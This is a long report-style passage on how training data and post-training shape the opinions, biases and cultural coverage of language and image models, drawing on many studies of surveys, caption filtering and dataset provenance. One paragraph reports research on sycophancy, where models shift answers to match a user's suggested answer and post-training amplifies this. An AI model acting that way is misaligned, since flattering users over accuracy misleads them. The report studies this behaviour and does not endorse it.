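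Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, gave an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from international surveys. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers still weren't closest to those of people who speak that language. This is compatible with the later finding that models describe some governments more favourably in those countries' national languages, because an answer can move toward Russian opinion and still be closer to American opinion.

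Telling the model to answer as a Russian moved it closer to Russian opinion overall, but it sometimes overshot. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer less than 1% of the time by default and 74% of the time when told to answer as a Russian.

The study by Durmus and colleagues doesn't show which stage of training made the model's answers resemble American ones. Most of the pretraining text was in English, and most of the people who rated the model's answers were North American. But when the researchers varied the amount of training on human ratings, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled.

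### Are opinion surveys of models reliable?

A model may choose option A because of its content or because it is labelled A. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested this by shuffling the order and letters of the options. For most questions, every model's choices depended significantly on letters and positions. Larger models were less sensitive to the order, but a preference for certain letters was common at every size.

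Random answering could explain some of the apparent closeness between base models and particular groups. Suppose a question has two options and a model chooses at random, giving each a probability of 50%. By the formula above, its similarity to a group that splits 55 to 45 is 0.95, and its similarity to one that splits 80 to 20 is 0.70. The model will appear closer to the more evenly divided group, even though its answers don't reflect any view. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they reordered the options, but this check can't rule out random answering, because a model that chooses at random gives each option the same probability in any order.

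Base models are particularly hard to survey. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo didn't answer yes or no when simply asked, so the researchers had to put examples in the prompt to compare them with the post-trained versions. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the lean on several, including one about stay-at-home parenting.

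*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research in which base models often seemed politically neutral and post-trained ones leaned left. Some of that neutrality may come from inconsistent answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) similarly suggests that very small models may score near the political centre because they respond only weakly to the statements they are tested on.

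A model's answers to direct questions may also reflect training to give socially acceptable responses. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* reports that earlier research found little open prejudice when prompts named a person's race, but substantial bias when African American English signalled race indirectly, particularly in models trained on human feedback. Post-training seems to have changed the answers to direct questions more than the underlying associations.

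Multiple-choice answers may not predict what an assistant writes in conversation. Developers often train assistants to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but Santurkar and colleagues found that some refused only 1% to 2% of the multiple-choice survey questions.

### How post-training changes opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. They post-trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, pausing at intervals to ask 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then labelled the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

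The choice of example answers made a large difference to the opinions a model expressed. After training on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, a small Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost entirely within the first tenth of training. After training instead on Alpaca, a set of model-generated tasks and answers, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points and its share of neutral ones barely changed. These shifts matched the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The makers of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and did not intend to change their opinions.

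Training on preferences between answers changed the models' stances very little, because the preferred and rejected answers in popular datasets usually took the same position and differed in style. When Bhatia and colleagues made pairs that took opposite positions, some methods did change the stances. Preference training on ordinary data can also have unplanned effects. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 became stronger during training on example answers and weaker during preference training.

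The clearest evidence that developers can set a model's opinions comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. For the political part of the study, they took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They made eleven training sets, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They measured the result with an agreement score,

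D / (D + R)

where D and R are the numbers of a model's answers that match the Democratic and Republican majorities. Eleven copies of one Llama base model ended up with scores ranging from 0.00 to 0.99. All eleven had the same pretraining, so it can't explain the differences between them.

The models also exaggerated the imbalance in their training sets. A model trained on a set with a modest Democratic majority favoured Democratic answers by a wider margin. This happened much less when the models reasoned before answering.

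The near-total control applies to reworded versions of the training questions. On new questions, the answers moved in the same direction but not as far. A developer can therefore set a model's answer on a chosen issue more reliably than its general outlook. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes ways to steer a model's political orientation in several languages without retraining, while the model generates an answer.

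Post-training can also weaken values that developers taught a model earlier. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, studied models that had learned compassion for animals in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Models then trained on coding data scored 32 percentage points higher on English questions about animal compassion than models trained on general helpfulness data. Adding a community's values in the earlier stages may therefore have little effect on the finished assistant if later training weakens them.

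### What survives post-training

Other experiments suggest that pretraining limits how far post-training can change a model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two base models, OLMo and T5, on both models' sets of example answers, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

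Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same post-training data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well groups separate, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by post-training data scored 0.028. Pretraining therefore had the larger influence, but even the groups that shared a base model overlapped a great deal. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text. The same pattern appeared with Llama 2 and Mistral. Itzhak and colleagues didn't test political opinions, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds there.

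For some biases, post-training seems to matter much more than pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines how hints in a prompt, such as a user's suggested answer, change what a model says. Four of five base models changed their answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as their post-trained versions. The base models contained a weak internal trace of the tendency, which post-training amplified three- to fivefold. Pretraining may therefore supply many tendencies that become visible only after post-training.

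Pretraining can also influence post-training through reward models, which score an assistant's answers in place of human raters and are usually built from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma by having them score every possible one-token answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One developer had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data, but the Llama model ranked variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma model ranked "Love" higher.

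Christian and colleagues found similar differences in the base models, and these persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data. Some of the apparent influence of human raters may therefore come from pretraining. But Llama and Gemma differ in more than their training text, so the researchers can't say whose writing led Llama to favour freedom and Gemma to favour love.

### Separating the two stages

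Apart from a community's presence in the data, pretraining probably has the most control over how well a model serves that community. Serving it well requires fluent language and knowledge of many facts, and post-training datasets are usually too small to teach much of either. Both stages affect how a model portrays a community. Post-training can teach the model to avoid insults, but its associations with a people's food, clothing and dialect come largely from pretraining. Pretraining has the least control over the opinions a model states, at least on issues that its developer chooses to address.

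To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers would have to pretrain models from scratch on two corpora with the same topics, quality and size but different positions on some issues. They would then post-train copies of each model on the same two datasets, and repeat every combination several times to measure chance variation. The table gives invented results for the share of answers that support a policy.

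| | Post-training data X | Post-training data Y |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 70% | 40% |
| Corpus B | 60% | 30% |

Here, changing the corpus shifts support by 10 percentage points and changing the post-training data shifts it by 30. If the bottom right figure were 10% instead, changing the corpus would shift support by 10 points with data X and 30 points with data Y. The effect of pretraining would then depend on the post-training data, so no single figure could describe it.

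Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining on different corpora too expensive for their own study. But it is feasible for small models, and researchers have pretrained them with and without text from websites that refuse AI crawlers. To test cultural knowledge the same way, researchers could pretrain one model on a corpus that includes a community's own writing and another on a corpus that replaces it with outsiders' writing on the same subjects. Small models may miss facts and views that larger ones would learn, so finding no difference between the two would be hard to interpret.

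## Images, speech and video: which people and places the collections show

Researchers have trained copies of image models from scratch on different collections of pictures, then tested whose homes and landmarks each copy could recognize. The results also matter for chatbots, because many process images with a model of this type.

### How a model learns from captions

The best-known model for matching pictures with text is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. It learns from pairs of pictures and text that developers collect from web pages. The text is usually alt text, a description in the page's code intended for people who use screen readers.

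Training raises the similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions. In SigLIP, Google's version, the penalty for a picture and a caption with similarity s is

log(1 + exp(−z(ts − b)))

where z is 1 if the two belong together and −1 if they don't, and t and b are numbers that the model learns. To name an object, the trained model compares a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a stove" and picks the closest.

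A picture's caption therefore determines whether the picture is useful for training. A developer who keeps only English captions discards a photograph of a Tehran kitchen captioned in Persian, even though the picture itself contains no Persian. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) estimates that image-caption pairs in English make up about a third of a random web crawl. Yet they are the majority in LAION-5B, DataComp and DFN, three popular training collections.

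### Filtering by how well picture and caption match

Developers have good reason to filter, because a lot of alt text is useless. Some is just a word like "blank", and some was written to attract search engines. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Developers extract image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, remove duplicates and try to remove sexual images. An existing model, usually OpenAI's CLIP, then scores how similar each image is to its caption, and developers discard every pair below a threshold. DataComp's threshold keeps the top 30%.

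OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so it works poorly for checking whether a Thai caption fits its picture. Hong and colleagues used CLIP to filter 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool, with no explicit rule about language. In a sample of 100,000, 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of those passed. With 30% of all pairs passing, English would rise to about 57% of the filtered collection (0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30), and only about 20% of the other pairs would pass.

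Pages from non-Western country domains also passed less often than pages from Western ones, and captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions that mentioned other groups. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate, probably because their captions describe pictures for sale.

The researchers used face recognition software on about 11,000 images that each showed one face. There were 42% more images labelled male than female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. The pattern varied with age, as the filter favoured girls over boys but older men over older women.

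Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes more of what was already scarce. Their results on race fit that description less well. Images that their method grouped as Black passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian ones, although white faces were two thirds of the sample. The labels are also guesses by software that makes more mistakes on some groups than others. The researchers acknowledge that a low pass rate may reflect poor captions on the sites where a group's pictures appear.

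### Which countries the captions name

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of captioned images, including DataComp and a cleaned-up version of LAION. They selected captions that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses, and used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the English captions that named a place, while African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (ρ = 0.82) but only weakly with its population.

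More than half of the captions gave no location, including over 80% of those for kitchens. If Americans are less likely than Kenyans to say which country their kitchen is in, the true American share is higher than the measured one. For eight categories, the researchers could compare LAION's captions with real-world figures, such as how many hotels each country has. On average, a third of countries appeared less than two thirds as often as those figures would predict.

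The language of the captions greatly affects which places appear. South America's share was 26.4% in Spanish captions, which suggests that many of the missing pictures are online and that a developer could include them by keeping Spanish text.

A country that appears in more pictures isn't necessarily portrayed more fully. Norway appeared more often than Mexico, but its pictures were less varied, and many showed mountains or bridges. Mexico's pictures covered more subjects, including police and migrants, but Mexicans might not choose to be portrayed that way.

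Basu and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early image generator trained on LAION. They generated 250 pictures of each thing in each country, using prompts like "photo of a car in India". The real pictures were 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. Generated Indian cars tended to be old and battered, while the real pictures showed many kinds. A model can evidently turn a varied set of pictures into a stereotype, so adding more pictures of India might not be enough to prevent this.

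### Household photos and the English filter

Captions show which places are in a collection. To test whether a model recognizes ordinary things in those places, researchers often use Dollar Street, a set of 38,479 photographs of household items from homes in 63 countries. Each photograph comes with the household's monthly income, which ranges from about $27 to almost $20,000 after adjusting for local prices, according to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025). Coverage is uneven, with 45 images from Canada and 4,704 from India. Another test, GeoDE, has about 62,000 crowdsourced photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions.

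Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, used these tests to measure the effect of an English-only filter. They trained SigLIP models on English image-caption pairs, on pairs from the whole web in their original languages, or on the same worldwide pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained each version three times, on 10 billion pairs each time, and the table gives the average accuracy. ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, consists mostly of pictures from a few Western countries.

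| Test | English pairs only | Worldwide pairs | Worldwide pairs, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |

The English filter raises ImageNet accuracy by about two points compared with the translated data, so a developer who relied on ImageNet would keep it. But the filter lowers accuracy on Dollar Street, mainly for poorer homes. The English-only model recognized 29.9% of items in households with less than $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. The worldwide data raised accuracy for Africa and South America and lowered it for North America and Europe.

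The reversal comes from whose pictures are in the test. If a filter changes accuracy by a points on Western pictures and by b points on all others, and Western pictures make up a share w of the test, the score changes by

wa + (1 − w)b

Suppose the filter raises a model's score by 2 points on Western pictures and lowers it by 5 points on the rest. The overall score would rise by 1.3 points on a test where 90% of the pictures are Western, but fall by 1.5 points on a test where half are.

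The landmark results show the kind of mistake involved. An English-only model labelled Tehran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Toronto.

Without translation, the gain on Dollar Street was too small to distinguish from chance. One reason may be that the tests use English labels, which puts a model trained in many languages at a disadvantage. When the researchers used only the image network and had it learn from a few examples which country a picture came from, both worldwide versions clearly beat the English one.

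Pouget and colleagues recommend training on worldwide data first and finishing on English. One model that spent the last sixth of its training on English pairs matched the English-only model's score on ImageNet and identified 45.9% of the landmarks, compared with 43.8% for the English-only model. However, the final stage removed most of the benefit of the worldwide data.

### What larger collections have changed

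Developers have since tried far more data. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, with no filter for language or quality. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the smaller collections were repeated during training. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs barely changed scores on Western tests but made the models better at identifying which country a picture came from.

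The income gap hardly moved. The table shows the largest model's accuracy on Dollar Street by monthly household income.

| Pairs in the collection | Under $200 | $200–685 | $685–1,998 | Over $1,998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32.3% | 44.9% | 58.4% | 64.5% |
| 10 billion | 33.9% | 46.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% |
| 100 billion | 34.1% | 48.2% | 62.2% | 66.1% |

Wang and colleagues say that scale reduces disparities, but on Dollar Street it did so only for their smallest model, not for the two larger ones. On GeoDE, the largest model scored 93.6% for Africa and 96.3% for Europe. Results on the two tests probably differ so much because GeoDE has fewer, more recognizable kinds of object and doesn't sort homes by income. A poor household's stove may be three stones around a fire, and a model that has learned "stove" from shop pictures won't recognize it.

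*STAMP* (2026) finds a similar pattern across many recent model designs. Better models do better on pictures from every income group, but they gain more on pictures from richer homes. The sample of 1,600 images leaves out the poorest households because it only includes homes with incomes of at least $210 a month.

More data helped some languages much more than others. Telugu captions made up 0.036% of the collection, about 36 million of its 100 billion pairs. Given a Telugu caption and 3,600 photographs, the largest model found the right one 20% of the time, up from 2% when it trained on the 1-billion-pair collection. Māori had about a million pairs, and the model still found the right photograph less than 1% of the time. Raising each of seven scarce languages to 1% of training improved results for those languages as a group and slightly worsened them for the others.

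Wang and colleagues also tested the matching filter on its own, by comparing 5 billion English pairs that CLIP had selected with 5 billion unselected ones. The selected pairs gave slightly better accuracy on ImageNet (76.1% against 75.7%) but worse accuracy on Dollar Street (48.6% against 50.6%). The richest homes lost 3.4 points and the poorest 0.8, so the filter narrowed the income gap by making the model worse for everyone. Accuracy at telling countries apart on Dollar Street fell much more, from 27% to 17%.

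A developer may be able to include the rest of the world without lowering its model's English scores. In *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Meta dropped the English requirement and the matching filter. They listed concepts in more than 300 languages, mostly from Wikipedia, and looked for captions that mentioned them. They kept every image-caption pair that mentioned a rare concept and only a fraction of those that mentioned common ones. If a language's limit is 170,000 captions per concept and a concept appears in 1.7 million, each of those captions has a one in ten chance of being selected for that concept.

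Their largest model, trained on worldwide data, scored 81.3% on ImageNet, compared with 80.5% for the same design trained only on English. A smaller model did worse on English tests when trained on worldwide data. The team also trained the worldwide models on more pairs to keep the amount of English the same, whereas Pouget and colleagues had kept the total fixed. Worldwide data can therefore improve English results, given a larger model and more training. Chuang and colleagues note that Google's SigLIP 2, by contrast, uses 90% English data.

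### Who makes speech and video datasets

Speech recognition and video models learn from separate collections. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who traced the origins of 3,916 public datasets released up to 2024. The audit covers 95 speech datasets, 104 video datasets and 3,717 text datasets for post-training, but no image collections. According to its table of makers' locations, those based in Africa or South America released very little of the data.

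| Makers' continent | Text (tokens) | Speech (hours) | Video (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 38.4% | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Europe | 55.4% | 18.8% | 22.0% |
| Asia | 6.1% | 38.8% | 23.1% |
| Oceania | 0.1% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Africa | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| South America | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These figures describe the organizations that assembled the datasets. An American university can compile recordings of Nigerian speakers, so the voices may be more varied than the table suggests. But these organizations still decide what to collect and how to label it.

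About 70% of the speech and video hours come from YouTube, where the author, owner and controller of a recording are often different people or companies. A woman who posts cooking videos in Wolof keeps her copyright and can choose a licence that lets anyone reuse them. But YouTube's terms forbid other companies to crawl the site, and they give its owner, Google, a licence that may extend to training models. A smaller developer that respects the terms can't use her videos, even if she wants it to.

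Only 25% of the text datasets, 33% of the speech datasets and 32% of the video datasets have licences that rule out commercial use. But when the auditors traced the material to its sources, they found that 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video had at least one source that restricts commercial use. For text, the restriction often comes from companies such as OpenAI, whose terms forbid using a model's output to build a competitor.

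The audit also measured whether coverage had become more equal since 2013. The number of languages had grown to more than 600 and the number of countries to 67, but equality among the makers' countries had not improved significantly in text, speech or video. In 2024 the Gini coefficient for those countries, on a scale from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for complete concentration, was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. Adding countries hardly changes the balance if, for example, ten new ones each contribute one small dataset while American organizations contribute hundreds.

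The measure is cumulative, so old datasets still count and any recent improvement would show up slowly. It also can't include private collections. Among the measures of language, only the spread of text across language families improved. Longpre and colleagues attribute most of the progress on languages to a few large projects, including Common Voice, for which volunteers record themselves reading sentences aloud. Most newer datasets cover a single language.

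## What fair representation would require

The Data Provenance Initiative's audit measured how evenly countries contribute to datasets, but few people would call it fair for Iceland and India to supply equal amounts of text. People who call a model unfair to a community usually have one of four other standards in mind. These can conflict, so a developer who promises "fair representation" has to say which one applies.

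### Four standards

Some people want proportionality, where a community's share of the training text matches its share of the population. They argue that people count equally whether or not they publish on the web. By this standard, Common Crawl has more than twice as much English as it should and less than a fifth of the Arabic it should. A developer still has to choose which population to match, such as everyone alive, the residents of one country or the people who use the product.

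Others care more about equal service. They want a Hausa speaker who asks about a child's fever to get an answer as accurate and affordable as an English speaker's, however much Hausa text that takes. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) use the term "access injustice" for unequal access to information through generative AI.

People may also judge a model by whether they recognize themselves in what it writes about them. Kay and colleagues cite a distinction between a "recognition deficit", in which others don't see a group at all, and "misrecognition", in which they see it but believe false things about it. Researchers often call both erasure. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) collects definitions of the term that range from omitting a group's language and experiences to invalidating nonbinary people's identities.

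Finally, a community may claim the right to decide how developers use its writing, including the right to stay out. People who hold this view can object even to a model that portrays them perfectly if nobody asked them first. An essay at Bot Populi calls participation without decision-making power "extractive inclusion". It argues that much of the world faces a dilemma, because datasets neglect its languages and attempts to fill the gaps often take cultural material without asking. Withdrawing later is also difficult. Desai and colleagues point out that a training dataset could hold the only surviving copy of a page its author has deleted.

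### How the standards conflict

A language's proportional share of the training text can be far too small for a model to serve its speakers well. Suppose a language has 100,000 speakers, or 0.00125% of the world's 8 billion people. Its proportional share of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be 125 million tokens. The TildeOpen team had 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian and still chose to repeat them in training. To serve speakers of the smaller language equally well, a developer would probably need to give them many times their proportional share.

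Equal service also requires a rule for trade-offs. Suppose one model answers 90% of a majority's questions correctly and 50% of a minority's, while another scores 72% and 64%. The first has the better average across the two groups, and the second is better for the group that does worse. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, discuss a formula for combining people's ratings of a model that can express this choice:

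w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is the score for person or group i, n is the number of people or groups, and α measures how much the developer dislikes inequality. With α = 0, the formula gives the average score. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score, and the developer should prefer the more equal model. A developer cannot determine which α to use from data, however much is available.

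Increasing a community's share of the training data can make a model's portrayal of that community worse. African American Language (AAL) makes up a tiny part of open corpora, and a developer could easily increase it by adding song lyrics. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents in AAL, 100 of them lyrics, and the developer adds 9,000 more lyrics. The amount of AAL rises tenfold, but lyrics rise from 10% to 91% of it. A prompt in AAL would then lead the model to produce mostly verse written for performance, although most speakers use AAL to talk to family, friends and neighbours. This is a prediction from the conditioning formula, not an experimental result.

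The annotators in Stranisci and colleagues' audit of filters faced the same conflict over individual sentences. They wanted to keep 22 sentences, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, because removing them would make sex workers less visible. They wanted to remove 41 others for presenting sex workers as commodities. Sex workers themselves might sort these sentences differently.

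Language models may work less well for a community that keeps its text out of training data. If a council of elders withholds an archive containing most of a language's text, models will probably write that language less well, including for speakers who wanted the archive used. The Norwegian experiments suggest that the loss depends on how easily other text can replace what is missing. Withholding ceremonial songs would probably make little difference to everyday use, but speakers could be much worse off without the only newspaper.

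This conflict also makes consent less free. A community that has to hand over its archive to get a usable model isn't in a strong position to refuse. A developer could reduce the pressure by paying speakers to write new text on terms they accept.

### Is filtering an epistemic injustice?

Critics of data filtering often borrow the term "testimonial injustice" from the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), who studies in *Testimonial Injustice* how people can be wronged as knowers. A testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than the evidence supports because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Her main example is Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, of rape, even though his lawyer has proved that he couldn't have caused the victim's injuries. In Fricker's reading, the jurors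 genuinely think he is guilty, because prejudice keeps them from believing him.

Neither honest nor careless mistakes count as testimonial injustice. Fricker imagines a philosopher who does a sloppy web search, mistakes a fellow ethicist for a medical doctor, and so gives his views on ethics too little weight. She is at fault for the error, but it isn't testimonial injustice because prejudice didn't cause it.

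Fricker's other kind of epistemic injustice, hermeneutical injustice, concerns the concepts a society shares. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of sexual harassment. Before women named it, those who experienced it struggled to explain what was wrong, even to themselves, because men had more power over which experiences were named. No individual commits this injustice, which Fricker calls "purely structural".

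Filtering a group's writing out of a corpus resembles testimonial injustice in that the group goes unheard, but a quality classifier doesn't estimate whether a page is true. C4's makers also didn't set out to delete harmless pages about gay people, so by Fricker's definition their blocklist looks more like a careless error.

The charge is stronger against developers who know what a filter does. The encyclopedia describes a boy called Solomon, who grows up in a small rural community believing that women are worse than men at abstract thought. His belief becomes irrational only when he studies alongside very capable women at university and still keeps it. Dodge and colleagues published their evidence against C4's blocklist in 2021, so a developer who adopts it now is more like Solomon at university. But Fricker's definition of prejudice also requires that bad feeling toward the group keep the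 belief in place. A developer who keeps the list because replacing it would take time is indifferent rather than prejudiced, which is a different wrong but may do as much harm.

A closer fit would be a human grader who marks down a sound explanation out of prejudice against its dialect. If a model learned to do the same from prejudiced text, Kay and colleagues would call it "amplified" testimonial injustice, in which generative AI magnifies biased views from its training data. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) extends the term to models that mistranslate what people write in less dominant languages. That seems too broad, because a model that mistranslates Quechua for lack of text is making the kind of error that Fricker excludes.

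Hermeneutical injustice fits filtering better because it doesn't require a prejudiced hearer. Suppose mothers first describe post-partum depression on personal forums, before doctors recognize it, and a quality classifier rejects the forums for being too personal. A model trained on the remaining text might describe tiredness and sadness without linking them as symptoms of an illness. This would hurt a new mother who asked for help but barely affect people who never have the condition.

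If filtering removed the mothers' forums from a corpus but kept later medical articles, the corpus would still contain the concept but not the mothers' own accounts of it. Filtering therefore risks hermeneutical injustice mainly for experiences that few people outside the filtered sources have written about. Researchers could test this by training models with and without the filtered writing, then checking whether each can interpret new first-person accounts.

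### Does a larger corpus bring more diversity?

Developers might hope to include everyone by collecting more text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argue that size doesn't guarantee diversity, because people drop out at each step between writing and training:

- Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online.
- Some sites make others unwelcome. The paper cites Twitter users who received death threats and had their own accounts suspended, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up.
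- People who go elsewhere are harder for crawlers to find. Some older adults write about ageism on blogs, for example, but few other sites link to them.
- Filters remove more of what is left. C4's blocklist includes "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so it deletes pages from sites that gay people built for themselves.

Collecting more text from the same sources reduces random error but doesn't correct the imbalance. If a group writes 1% of the text a crawler can reach, its writing will make up about 1% of a corpus of any size.

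Bender and colleagues also warn of "value-lock", in which a model preserves attitudes that society has since left behind. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and also wrote about earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned from the earlier, less complete coverage. Bender and colleagues recommend choosing what to put into a corpus, instead of gathering everything and removing the worst, and collecting only as much as a team can document.

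The amount of text a group has matters as well as its share. If a group's 1% grows from a million pages to ten million, a model can learn much more about that group. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, for example, a much larger collection made the model far better with Telugu captions, but it still failed on nearly all Māori ones. A larger collection can therefore improve service for groups that have enough text, but it doesn't make the groups' shares more proportional.

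Choosing training text carefully has drawbacks. A selective corpus can be narrow, as WebText was, and a deliberately inclusive one like ROOTS takes many people to build. A corpus small enough to document fully might also train a model too weak to serve the people in it. Value-lock is less of a problem than it was in 2021, because assistants can now look up recent pages.

Some later evidence also complicates the claim that every step favours dominant groups. For example, the filters Lucy and colleagues tested didn't consistently do so. Bender and colleagues also claim that English web text overrepresents white supremacist and misogynistic views, which they infer largely from who takes part online. But the datasets Ceron and colleagues later examined leaned left. A corpus can lean left and still contain too much racism, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it shows the risk of inferring views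 from demographics. The narrower argument that size doesn't guarantee diversity doesn't depend on that inference.

### Three forms of pluralism

Even a community with plenty of text has more than one opinion for a model to learn. Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model could reflect disagreement. Suppose 70% of a country's people think adults should house their ageing parents and 30% don't.

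An Overton-pluralistic model would explain both views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. They don't apply this definition to questions with an established correct answer. The main danger is false balance, which a model could reduce by stating how much support each view has.

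Overton pluralism requires pretraining data that covers every reasonable view well enough for the model to learn it, but each view's share of the data needn't match its share of the population. Post-training can then teach the model to present the views together. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with one small model, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to combine their answers. Such post-training probably can't add a view that the model never learned.

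If the user asked, a steerable model would answer as a particular group or school of thought would. This requires detailed coverage of the group, including its own arguments and internal disagreements. If most of the text about a group comes from outsiders, the model may learn a stereotype. Good provenance records would help developers show the model which text came from the group itself.

A distributionally pluralistic model would say yes in about 70% of conversations and no in about 30%. In symbols, for a question x, an answer y and a population G,

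P(y | x, model) = P(y | x, G)

A model could represent a population by expressing each opinion as often as people hold it. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd in an adviser, since two people with the same problem could get opposite advice. The model would also repeat harmful opinions in the same proportion.

Distributional pluralism places the strictest requirements on the data. Sorensen and colleagues suggest pretraining on more text from the population in question, but the balance of views in that text depends on how much each person writes. If nine in ten people hold view A, and the tenth holds view B but writes nine times as much, half the text will support B. A developer could correct this by weighting each group's text by its share of the population divided by its share of the text, which is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for B. However, the developer would need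 to know which group wrote each text, and corpora rarely include that information.

Post-training can also undo the match between a model's answers and a population's. Sorensen and colleagues compared the distributions of models' and people's answers to international survey questions, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions are identical.

| Model | From Americans, base | From Americans, post-trained | From Japanese, base | From Japanese, post-trained |
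|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Every post-trained model was further from both populations than its base model. But even the base models were further from Americans and from Japanese than the two populations were from each other (0.26). The base models may look closer partly because they spread their answers more widely, and Sorensen and colleagues say this needs more study.

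Developers can instead train a model directly on a population's answers. *PLURAL* (2026) did this with preferences from particular countries. The models' answers moved closer to each country's average but became less diverse. Developers can also combine models trained on different communities' text, weighting each model by its community's population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

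None of the three forms gives a community any say over the use of its text.

### Should a model follow the truth instead?

One objection is that a model should follow truth and sound argument, regardless of demographics. The right dose of a medicine doesn't depend on how many people believe it is right. Even on moral questions, a view deserves weight for the reasons behind it, not its popularity. A developer who weighted views by population would mislead everyone, including the communities the policy was supposed to help.

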